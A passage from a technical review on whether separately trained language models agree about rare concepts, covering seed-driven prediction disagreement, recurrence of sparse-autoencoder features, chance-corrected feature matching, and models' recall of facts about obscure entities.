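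The best single predictor of whether a word kept the same neighbours after retraining was how close its nearest neighbour was. A neighbour that is much closer than the others is likely to stay on the list, whereas a small change can reorder many neighbours at similar distances. Names of antibiotics such as "puromycin" and "cefotaxime" formed a stable group in the biology articles, although most people would consider them uncommon words. "Demurrage" might be similarly stable in a model trained on shipping documents, where it has close relatives like "laytime". However, Pierrejean and Tanguy left out words with fewer than 100 occurrences, so they did not test the rarest words in the text.

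### From small models to current ones

The Pythia copies that Fehlauer and colleagues used are thousands of times smaller than the largest current models. The results show that random choices in training can be enough to make predictions differ, and that they differ more for some tokens than for others. They don't show which tokens copies of today's largest models would agree on. Gu and colleagues found that larger models can learn rarer facts, so a token that is too rare for a small model may be common enough for a large one.

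Retraining large models is expensive, and few researchers do it. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization? (2026)* uses three seeds for models of up to 3.1 billion parameters and notes that such replication is uncommon at this scale. Most studies with repeated runs report benchmark scores. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior (2026)*, three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. *Physics of Language Models (2025)*, by contrast, reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the order of the training data was fixed. Even similar scores do not imply similar answers, since the copies could be right about different questions.

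Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement directly in several families of models. In the released families with independently trained copies, disagreement fell as a power of model size, with exponents of about 0.14 to 0.20, so copies of a model ten times as large disagree 27% to 37% less. The exponent was only about 0.08 in small character-level models that the researchers trained themselves. If the trend in the released families held from 410 million parameters to a trillion, between a fifth and a third of the disagreement would remain. That is a long extrapolation, and the trend is an average over all tokens, so it does not show how much disagreement would remain on rare ones.

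They also found that copies disagreed more on specialised material, including chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, than on ordinary web text. Copies of larger models still disagreed less on this material. These results are closer to the question of rare concepts, because such texts are unusual in many training sets. But the texts also differ from prose in structure and difficulty, so rarity may not be the cause of the greater disagreement.

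In larger models, copies may also disagree more on less common words because those words' input vectors keep more of their random starting arrangement. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* tracked the input vectors of the 1,000 most frequent words in a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Training changes a token's vector only when the token occurs. By the end, the arrangement of the top 100 words bore no trace of its random start, while less frequent words kept some correlation with theirs. Copies with different starting vectors should therefore keep different traces. But the study used one training run per model, and later layers could correct for these differences. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' character-level models, different starting weights or a different data order alone seems to produce almost all of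 the disagreement. Changing the data order as well as the starting weights added only about 4%. They also trained copies that shared their starting weights and an initial stretch of training, then saw the remaining data in different orders. The law they fitted to the results predicts that copies sharing only the first 0.5% of training keep about 92% of the disagreement between fully independent copies.

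Companies often build different products on the same trained model, so many commercial agents are not independent copies. The same law predicts about 63% less disagreement between copies that share the first half of their training. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models (2026)* compared how models distribute attention over the words of a document. Agreement was 0.97 between a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions, 0.82 between Pythia copies with different seeds, and 0.76 between models from different laboratories with different data and tokenizers. The Pythia figure comes from longer documents, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. If the exporter's and shipowner's agents both run on versions of one base model, they will probably agree about "demurrage" more often than two separately trained copies would, whether or not the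 base model learned the right meaning.

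## Whether rarely active features recur

Copies of a model that differ only in their random seed can disagree in their predictions, most of all where the next token is uncommon. Predictions reveal little about the concepts behind them, so some researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features inside the models and check whether the same features appear in a second run. In several of these studies, features that fire rarely recur less often. But most of the studies trained both autoencoders on the same model, so their results can't show whether different models agree less on rare concepts. Far fewer studies test whether different models have the same features.

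### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder starts from a model's representation $h$ at one position in a text. It calculates a strength for each of its features, sets most of the strengths to zero, and rebuilds $h$ as well as it can from the rest:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ is the list of strengths, $\sigma$ is the step that sets most of them to zero, and $\hat h$ is the rebuilt representation. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat h$ close to $h$. In the TopK design, which most recent studies use, only the $k$ strongest features stay active at each position. An older design sets no fixed limit and instead adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty).

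Suppose a representation is (6, 3, 0), and one autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). With strengths 6 and 3, these rebuild it exactly. A second autoencoder, trained from another seed, has learned (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and (2/3, −1/3, −2/3). Strengths of 6 and 3 on those directions also rebuild it exactly, again using two features.

Researchers usually decide whether the two runs found the same features by measuring the cosine similarity between directions, which is 0 when they are at right angles. Most of the studies below require a cosine of at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. In the example, the highest cosine between the runs is 0.67, so by this standard they share no features, although they describe the same representation equally well.

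A cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports that the average size of their cosine is about 0.035 in 512 dimensions. But this comparison only makes sense within one model's space. Between two models, researchers have to compare when the features fire instead, which causes problems for features that rarely fire.

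### Two autoencoders on one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on identical data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 30% of their 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% of their 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one run appeared in none of the others.

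Many of the features without a partner were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its firing well. Its closest partner in the second run had a cosine of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments inside longer words. Both autoencoders were trained on the same model, but a researcher with only the second one might have concluded that the model lacked this concept.

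In this study, how often a feature fired had no simple relation to whether other runs also found it. The features that fired most often recurred in all eight of the other runs, and those that fired least often recurred in none. But between these extremes, many unshared features fired more often than features that every run had found. Paulo and Belrose also observe that firing rates seemed to fall as similarity between runs rose.

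With only a few runs, it is hard to tell whether a feature never recurs or just happened not to recur in those runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of those runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. On average, the unstable features fired at 0.18% of text positions and the stable ones at 0.44%.

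Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. They mentioned phrases only 4% of the time, compared with 32% for stable features. Many unstable features thus seem to detect pieces of spelling, punctuation or capital letters. Few people would call these low-frequency patterns rare concepts.

The unstable features also mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted randomly chosen features from the rebuilt representations and put the results back into the model. They deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for the unstable ones firing less often, but deleting the unstable features still damaged the predictions far less.

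The individual features did not recur, but they occupied a similar space in each run. The main directions among one run's unstable features also accounted for most of the variation among those of other runs. Likewise, the features of the two autoencoders in the example don't match but can describe the same vector. To test whether this mechanism could produce unstable features on its own, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in a space of 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while the features they found in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

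That experiment shows how instability can arise, though not that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way. Still, a feature's absence from an autoencoder is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. The model may represent the information in the same place, while each autoencoder divides that place up differently.

Longer training does not eliminate unstable features either. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the autoencoders' training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, nearly all the stable features disappeared, which suggests that recurrence, at least in this case, reflects something the model learned. This makes it more useful in this respect than CKA and the neighbour score, which Usama and Chang found to be higher for untrained models than for trained ones.

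### How rare the unstable features are

A feature with a firing rate of 0.18% fires about once every 560 tokens, or 1.8 million times over the billion tokens in each of Gerasimov and colleagues' main training runs. A feature for a word that occurs once in ten million tokens would fire about 100 times, so "rare" means something very different here than it does for words like "demurrage".

Autoencoder training also discourages very rare features. Gerasimov and colleagues' procedure treats a feature as dead if it has not fired in more than 20 consecutive batches of 8,192 tokens, or about 164,000 tokens. It then trains the feature to reduce the reconstruction error left by the active features. A feature for a word that occurs once in ten million would count as dead nearly all the time, so the procedure would keep retraining it to represent something else. Similar rules are standard because unused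 features waste capacity.

An autoencoder of this size therefore probably has no feature for "demurrage". It would have to represent the word with more general features, such as those for payments, delays and shipping. If those features recur, two autoencoders could represent a rare word similarly even if neither has a feature for it. The studies of recurrence don't test this, because they examine individual features and not the combinations that rare words activate.

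### What predicts recurrence

A lower average firing rate among unstable features doesn't show that rarity makes them unstable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reported that features that fire often are more consistent between runs. That finding led Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, to test how well firing rate predicts which features recur.

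Lim and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Pythia 70M and labelled a feature stable if it recurred in both other runs and unstable if it recurred in neither. They tried to predict the label from measurements of a single run. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

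| Measurement from a single run | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Firing rate | 0.61 |
| Average strength when active | 0.78 |
| Contribution to rebuilding the representation | 0.80 |
| Neighbour crowding | 0.82 |
| All six measurements together | 0.87 |
| All except firing rate | 0.87 |

Neighbour crowding is the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same autoencoder. Firing rate added nothing to the other measurements. On GPT-2, it did no better than guessing, scoring 0.49.

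This last result seems to conflict with that of Gerasimov and colleagues, who also used GPT-2 and found a clear difference in average firing rates. A few stable features that fire extremely often can raise an average, whereas AUROC depends only on the order of the features. The two studies also used different layers and different text. Lim and colleagues left out features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, because other measurements of them would be unreliable. That removed only about 3% of the features on Pythia 70M, but they were the rarest ones, and firing rate might matter more among them.

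Lim and colleagues had expected crowding to have the opposite effect, because every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices. Features in crowded regions might also pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of their true counterpart. To rule this out, the researchers checked when the matched features fired. The median correlation between matched pairs was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Matches were closest in the most crowded regions.

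The antibiotic names in Pierrejean and Tanguy's retrained word vectors also had close neighbours and were similarly stable. Both results suggest that an uncommon concept with close neighbours may recur more reliably than a more common one without them. The comparison is loose, however, because a feature's neighbours are other features and a word's neighbours are other words.

Comparing autoencoder designs on the same model provides further evidence against rarity as the main cause of instability. In a TopK autoencoder, the average firing rate can't exceed $k$ divided by the number of features. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 80, this limit rose from 0.20% to 0.49%. The unstable share of features rose from 5% to 12%, though it should have fallen if firing more often made features stable. With the older L1 design, at a sparsity close to that of the main experiment, less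 than 1% of the features were unstable, but these autoencoders rebuilt the representations less accurately.

Training choices can have even larger effects. Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the size of the weights to autoencoders on Pythia 70M. Among the features that remained in use, the share that strictly matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the autoencoder they examined most closely, only 1,699 of 16,384 features remained in use. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer features, in which case a smaller autoencoder might do as well. The penalty could raise the share of matching features partly by removing the weakly used ones that are least likely to recur. Song and colleagues also argue that consistency depends on design, and report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features when the design is suitable.

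### One dominant direction

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important features recurred less than the average feature in seven of ten language models. They measured a feature's importance by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed it. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. These results count against the explanation that rare features recur less because they are less important to the model. If that were the reason, the most important features should recur most.

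The cause was a single direction in each model's representations. Language models produce a few extremely large values, called massive activations, often at the first token of a text. In the middle layers of the ten models, these values made that direction account for 70% to 99.9% of the variation. An autoencoder has to rebuild the direction accurately, and it can do so in many ways.

For instance, suppose that the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the autoencoder must produce (6, 0). It could use one feature that points along (1, 0), with strength 6, or it could use (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 5, because their sideways parts cancel. The TopK design doesn't favor either solution, and each run learns its own set of partly aligned features. If someone deletes the first of the pair, the sideways part of the second no longer cancels, and the model receives (3, −4). The features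 therefore look very important, although another run might use completely different ones.

Two experiments support this explanation. A penalty on total strength should favour the one-feature solution, which needs a total strength of 6, over the two-feature solution, which needs 10. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or accuracy. They also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised recurrence among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

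This mechanism doesn't depend on how often a feature fires, but it affects only about 1% of the features in use. Across the whole dictionary (an autoencoder's full set of features), the sharing rate stayed between 44% and 68% after the correction. The dominant direction therefore explains why the most important features failed to recur, but not why a third to a half of the ordinary ones also failed to. The dominant direction also reconciles the result with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features matter more, because they deleted features at random and would seldom have picked the few that rebuild it.

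Delisle and Tan also show how an average can hide poor reconstruction of everything outside one dominant direction. Their autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside that direction. Most of what a model has learned about uncommon words probably lies outside it. "Jellyfish" distorted CKA in the same way in the toy example.

### Rare features in pruned models

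In one study, rare features seem to survive pruning more often than frequent ones. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero to make it smaller. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained autoencoders on three small language models before and after pruning. They divided the original features into five equal groups by firing rate and counted how many in each group had a match in the pruned model. In 11 of 17 conditions, the share with a match fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent.

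The table gives some of the results. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, and Wanda also accounts for the size of the inputs each weight multiplies. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model and pruning | Perplexity before and after | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% by magnitude | 64 and 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
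| Llama 3.2 1B, 30% by Wanda | 18 and 21 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% by magnitude | 18 and 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% |

Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many features share, while rare ones depend on specialised weights that pruning is less likely to remove.

However, the last row doesn't fit that account well. A perplexity of 2,583 means that the model could barely predict text, yet more than three-quarters of its rarest features counted as intact. Another of their results suggests a simpler explanation. When they trained autoencoders from different seeds on the same model, pruned or unpruned, only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched, whereas 50% to 80% matched between the original and a lightly pruned model. Since a lightly pruned model can hardly resemble the original more than the original resembles itself, the gap probably comes from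 the autoencoders' seeds.

Borobia and colleagues take the large gap to confirm that they measured real effects of pruning. But they used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons. If the autoencoders on both versions of a model started from seed 0, each pair of features began with the same direction. In a TopK autoencoder, a feature learns mainly from the positions where it fires, so the rarest features would move least from their shared starting point and match best, regardless of how pruning had changed the model. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about earlier work that matched features between layers, because all of its autoencoders started from the same seed. Until someone separates the two explanations by repeating the pruning comparison with different seeds on each side, the result is poor evidence that models preserve rare concepts.

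### Matches expected by chance

When researchers match features by when they fire, rare features are at a disadvantage from the start. A common measure is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of positions where both features fire divided by the number where at least one does. If two unrelated features each fire at a share $p$ of positions, their expected overlap is about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

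| Firing rate of both features | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.053 |
| 30% | 0.176 |

If an overlap of 0.1 counts as a match, two unrelated features that each fire at more than about 18% of positions will usually match, while unrelated features that each fire at 1% almost never will. Frequent features could therefore seem to recur more often than rare ones even if neither kind actually recurred.

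The remedy is a firing-rate-matched null. For each feature, researchers draw random sets of positions, each the same size as the set where the feature fires, and count how often these random sets have a match. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, used this method to check a new type of autoencoder that saves storage by keeping most entries of each feature's direction at zero. In its most compressed version, 85% of the features had an overlap below 0.1 with every feature of an ordinary autoencoder, but 97% of the random sets also failed to match, so the 85% figure alone doesn't show that the features are very different. In a less compressed version, 60% of the features and 100% of the random sets had no match. Between two ordinary autoencoders that differed only in their seed, 68% of the features had no match.

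The real features matched more often than expected by chance, but the raw count of unmatched features partly reflected their rarity. Unmatched features had a median firing rate of 0.8% to 1.0%, compared with at least 2.5% for the few with a strong match. That difference alone doesn't show that rare features are less reproducible.

The correction can even reverse a ranking. In an invented case, 10% of rare features and 50% of frequent ones find a match, while random sets of the same sizes would match 0% and 45% of the time. The same rescaling that corrects alignment scores for chance gives

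$$\frac{0.10-0}{1-0}=0.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.50-0.45}{1-0.45}=0.09$$

The rare features then recur slightly more often than the frequent ones.

Comparing directions avoids this bias because it doesn't depend on when features fire. Lim and colleagues checked this method by rotating one autoencoder's directions at random, and no pair reached a cosine of 0.7. But an autoencoder learns a rare feature's direction from fewer examples, so two runs may learn different directions for it even if both have found the same concept.

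### Features in different models

All of these problems also affect comparisons between models. If two autoencoders trained on one model share only 30% of their features, two autoencoders trained on different models could share few even if the models were identical inside. Recurrence within one model is therefore the baseline for judging recurrence between models. Suppose that 60% of frequent features and 20% of rare ones recur within a model, and that 45% and 15% recur between models. The rate between models is three-quarters of the rate within a model for both groups, so the models differ no more on rare features than on frequent ones. None of the cross-model studies here reports its results relative to this baseline.

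*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of whether features recur across models. The researchers ran the same text through two language models with the same tokenizer and paired the features whose activity correlated best. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. They then tested whether the features in these pairs were arranged similarly in the two models.

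Features were arranged similarly in different models by one measure, SVCCA, which drops the smaller directions of variation in each set of features and finds combinations of the rest that correlate well across the two sets. It gave 0.70 between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A measure based on the distances between features gave only 0.195, still far above chance. Features for everyday subjects such as time, emotions and countries also tended to have similar arrangements in different models.

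Lan and colleagues did not sort their results by firing rate, and their text sample was too small to reveal much about rare features. For the Gemma models, it had 22,500 tokens. A feature that fires at 0.18% of positions would fire about 40 times in that sample, while one that fires once in 100,000 tokens would probably not fire at all. The 20% of pairs that remained after filtering were also the ones most likely to match. The high score therefore shows that language models share part of their structure, but not how large that part is or whether it includes uncommon concepts.

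In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder for three vision models at once, so they didn't have to match features afterwards. The autoencoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, but all three models share a single list of 6,144 features. At each training step, it converts one model's representation of a picture into feature strengths and tries to rebuild all three models' representations from those strengths. Each feature should therefore stand for the same thing in every model.

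Thasarathan and colleagues measured how universal a feature was by counting the image patches on which it fired in all three models. This count had a correlation of 0.63 with the feature's importance, which depends on its average strength over all patches. Among features with at least 1,000 joint firings, the correlation was 0.89. They conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal.

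Part of that correlation is built into the measurements. A feature that fires on more patches has more chances to fire jointly, and its average strength is also higher because fewer of the values in the average are zero. A fairer measure is the proportion of a feature's firings that all three models share. For roughly the 100 most important features, this was 50% to 80%, and it declined gradually further down the ranking. Overall, it was 27% to 34%, depending on the model. But chance affects proportions too. If three models fired independently, each on half of the patches, the other two would both fire on a quarter of the patches where any one model fired. If each fired on 1% of patches, that proportion would be one in 10,000. Thasarathan and colleagues did not compare their results with what chance would produce at the same firing rates, so the study only suggests that features common to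 several models fire more often.

The training method also favours shared features, since a feature that helps reconstruct the activations of three models reduces the error more than one that helps with a single model. Only 23% to 38% of the joint autoencoder's features had a counterpart in an autoencoder trained on one of the models alone, even with a lower cosine threshold of 0.5. The joint autoencoder may therefore miss concepts that only one model represents.

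Some features of this kind still appeared. Several fired only for DINOv2, the vision model that Koepke and colleagues also used, and responded to converging perspective lines and tilted views, both common in photographs. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute these features to DINOv2's training, which rewards consistency between different views of a picture. Two models can thus differ in whether they have a feature because of what their training rewarded, even when examples of it are common.

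## What models know about rare entities

Two models can have matching features for a small town and both place it in the wrong country. Comparing their representations would not reveal the error. To find such errors, researchers ask models questions with known answers, sometimes sorting the questions by how well known the subject is.

### The first measurements

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document had to mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten such documents, and more than 55% of questions with around 10,000.

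Questions about obscure things don't seem to be inherently harder, because people given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents, which is good evidence that the number of relevant documents itself affects accuracy.

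They also counted the relevant documents for each question in five collections of training text, and the counts had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between collections. A fact that is rare in one company's data is therefore probably rare in another's, so their models are more likely to share gaps in knowledge.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions that measures an entity's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a version of GPT-3 scored 19%. Increasing model size improved scores mainly on popular entities. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, since a person's name often suggests a nationality, and "red" is a fair guess when the question asks for a colour.

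Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated their own trend and estimated that BLOOM would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. A year later, *Head-to-Tail* (2023) reported that GPT-4 was still less accurate on obscure entities than on popular ones, and that its accuracy on popular entities was only 48% for general topics.

### The gap in current models

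Newer models answer far more of these questions, but they still do worse on obscure subjects. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) had models write freely about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, then used an automatic checker to compare each statement with Wikipedia. Even leading models made things up about some of these entities, roughly three-quarters of which were in the least popular of three groups.

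The least popular group includes the River Yare and the Renault Avantime, which are hardly unknown. The researchers also left out entities with very short Wikipedia articles, because the checker would have had too little text to check statements against. Checking against Wikipedia can also make a model seem less accurate about obscure entities than it is, since a short article supports fewer true statements than a long one. Different entities can also share a name. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and a model that describes the wrong one makes a different kind of mistake from a model that invents its facts.

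*Beyond Questions* (2026) measured the share of a model's claims about an entity that are correct (precision) and the share of the facts about that entity that the model produces (recall). The study sorted entities into three groups by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and sampled 200 from each group.

| Model | Precision, from least to most popular | Recall, from least to most popular |
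|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76%, 75%, 79% | 24%, 29%, 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51%, 51%, 63% | 26%, 28%, 36% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51%, 53%, 54% | 8%, 6%, 8% |

GPT-5.4 was almost as accurate about obscure entities as about popular ones, but it produced fewer of the facts about the obscure ones. DeepSeek V3.2 also made more false statements about them. Two models that merely leave out different facts rarely contradict each other, so false statements affect agreement more than omissions do.

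Much of the progress on rare entities seems to come from model size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count. At a given size, newer models gained only about 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

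Li's questions are less useful for testing whether models of similar size get the same rare facts right. Li removed questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, judging them probably ambiguous. This filter makes sense for estimating a model's size, but it also discards real cases in which a smaller model gets an obscure fact right and a larger one gets it wrong.

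### Stored facts that a model fails to use

A model may give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but the question didn't prompt it to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish these causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and asked it to continue the passage or to answer a question about the next fact. If it was right in most of eight attempts at either task, they counted the fact as encoded.

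They then asked four questions about the fact without the passage. Two were in the original direction, such as where Oasis played its first show, and two were in reverse, such as which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as recalled only if the model was mostly right on all four. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the pages. "Thinking" means the model works through intermediate text before it answers.

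| | Least-viewed fifth | Most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without thinking, of those encoded | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with thinking, of those encoded | 83.4% | 95.9% |

For this model, failure to store facts explains little of the gap. It had stored nearly all the rare facts but could directly recall less than two-thirds of them. Thinking let it recall over half of the remainder. Storage failures mattered more in small models. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion, which is consistent with the argument that limited capacity keeps rare facts out of smaller models.

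The counting rules may exaggerate the contrast between storage and recall, because a fact needs to pass only one of two tests to count as encoded but all four to count as recalled. Suppose that a model passes each test 96% of the time for popular facts and 89% of the time for rare ones, and that the tests are independent. The recall rates are then

$$0.96^4 = 0.85 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.89^4 = 0.63$$

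while the encoding rates are

$$1-0.04^2 = 0.998 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.11^2 = 0.988$$

A seven-point difference on every test would thus look like a large gap in recall and almost no gap in storage. Tests of the same fact are not independent, so this effect should be smaller in practice. The conclusion that large models store most of these rare facts does not depend on this effect. However, the tested facts all come from Wikipedia articles, so they leave out much of what a charter lawyer knows.

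*The Future of Facts* (2026) reports similar evidence from controlled training, where models needed less exposure to a fact to recognise it as true than to produce it. Between these two thresholds, a model can confirm a fact but not state it. The same pattern appeared in current models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, and more reasoning effort did not close the gap. Calderon and colleagues also found that thinking narrowed the difference between rare and popular facts but did not remove it.

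Two models can therefore contain the same fact and still give different answers. Suppose that both have stored it and that each recalls it independently, at Gemini 3 Pro's rates without thinking. The chance that exactly one of them answers correctly is

$$2\times0.633\times0.367 = 0.46$$

for a rare fact and

$$2\times0.846\times0.154 = 0.26$$

for a popular one. The models would disagree far more often about rare facts even though both had learned them. Real models' failures probably coincide to some degree, which would lower both figures.

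### Reading an answer that the model does not give

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked inside models for answers that the models failed to give. They gave 500 PopQA questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A model normally converts its representation into a score for every possible token only after the last layer. Ruscio and Thompson applied the same conversion to the middle layers to see which answers scored highest there.

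When a question asks for a city, any city name could score highly, so the test compared the first token of the right answer with the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. The right answer counted as readable only if its first token scored higher than all the others. The test was repeated with two trained decoders, and a third was trained on random labels as a control.

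| Method | Failures in which the right answer was readable |
|---|---|
| Direct conversion of the middle layers | 23% to 42% |
| Conversion with a correction for each layer | 33% to 43% |
| Decoder trained to pick out right answers | 27% to 31% |
| The same decoder trained on random labels | 10% to 15% |

The trained decoder clearly beat the control, so the right answer can be recovered in some cases where a model answers wrongly. But it is hard to tell which cases these are, because the three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures across the eight models.

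A correct answer to a reworded prompt is a better sign that a model has a fact. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 cases per model in which changing the instructions and layout, but not the question, turned a wrong answer into a right one. They then copied the model's internal state from the successful prompt into the failed one, about three-quarters of the way through the network. This produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question. In these cases the model had the fact, and the instructions and layout determined whether it answered correctly.

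In another experiment, the researchers raised the right answer's score in the final layer to the level typical of the model's successes. The right token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of the cases the model had previously failed, but only 31% to 38% of the full answers were correct. This is little evidence about hidden knowledge, because the researchers had to supply the right answer, and the edit worked no better when that answer had been readable before the edit.

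Ruscio and Thompson looked at how common the answers' tokens were, but did not compare rare entities with popular ones. In about 67% to 82% of failures, the model's average state already favoured the wrong token over the right one, and this preference was stronger for common tokens. Yet removing the direction associated with frequency fixed only 2% to 5% of failures, so a general bias towards common tokens explains few of the errors by itself.

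*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of rarity. It took questions that two small models answered wrongly with at least 95% confidence, and found the right answer's rank among the model's possible tokens. For Mistral-7B, the median rank was 42 on PopQA's obscure entities and 6 on TriviaQA, a quiz about better-known things. For Qwen-8B, the ranks were 16 and 5. When small models are confidently wrong, they seem to rank the right answer lower if the subject is rare. But the two question sets also differ in style, which may explain part of the gap. These results don't necessarily conflict with those for Gemini 3 Pro, since a much larger model can store rare facts that these models never learned.

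### Competition from a more common association

A model can store a fact and still answer incorrectly because another association is stronger. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that had to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The prompt described a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but had no link to the All-Stars. The correct answer was Stewart, because Clapton was linked to the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the record label's stronger association with Clapton outweighed the clue about the All-Stars.

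To test whether frequency can cause this, they invented 50 pairs of people and continued the training of three models on facts about them. The two people in each pair shared certain facts, but the training text mentioned one of those facts more often for one of them. As the imbalance grew, all three models increasingly favoured the person mentioned more often with that fact. At the largest imbalance, the shift in preference was about nine times as large in Ministral 3 as in Llama 3.2.

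The meanings of "demurrage" may compete in the same way. If web pages mostly use the word for container charges, that meaning could prevail even in a model that has also learned the meaning in ship charters. Tong and colleagues' results suggest that the prevailing meaning could differ between two models trained on the same imbalance.

### Facts seen once or never

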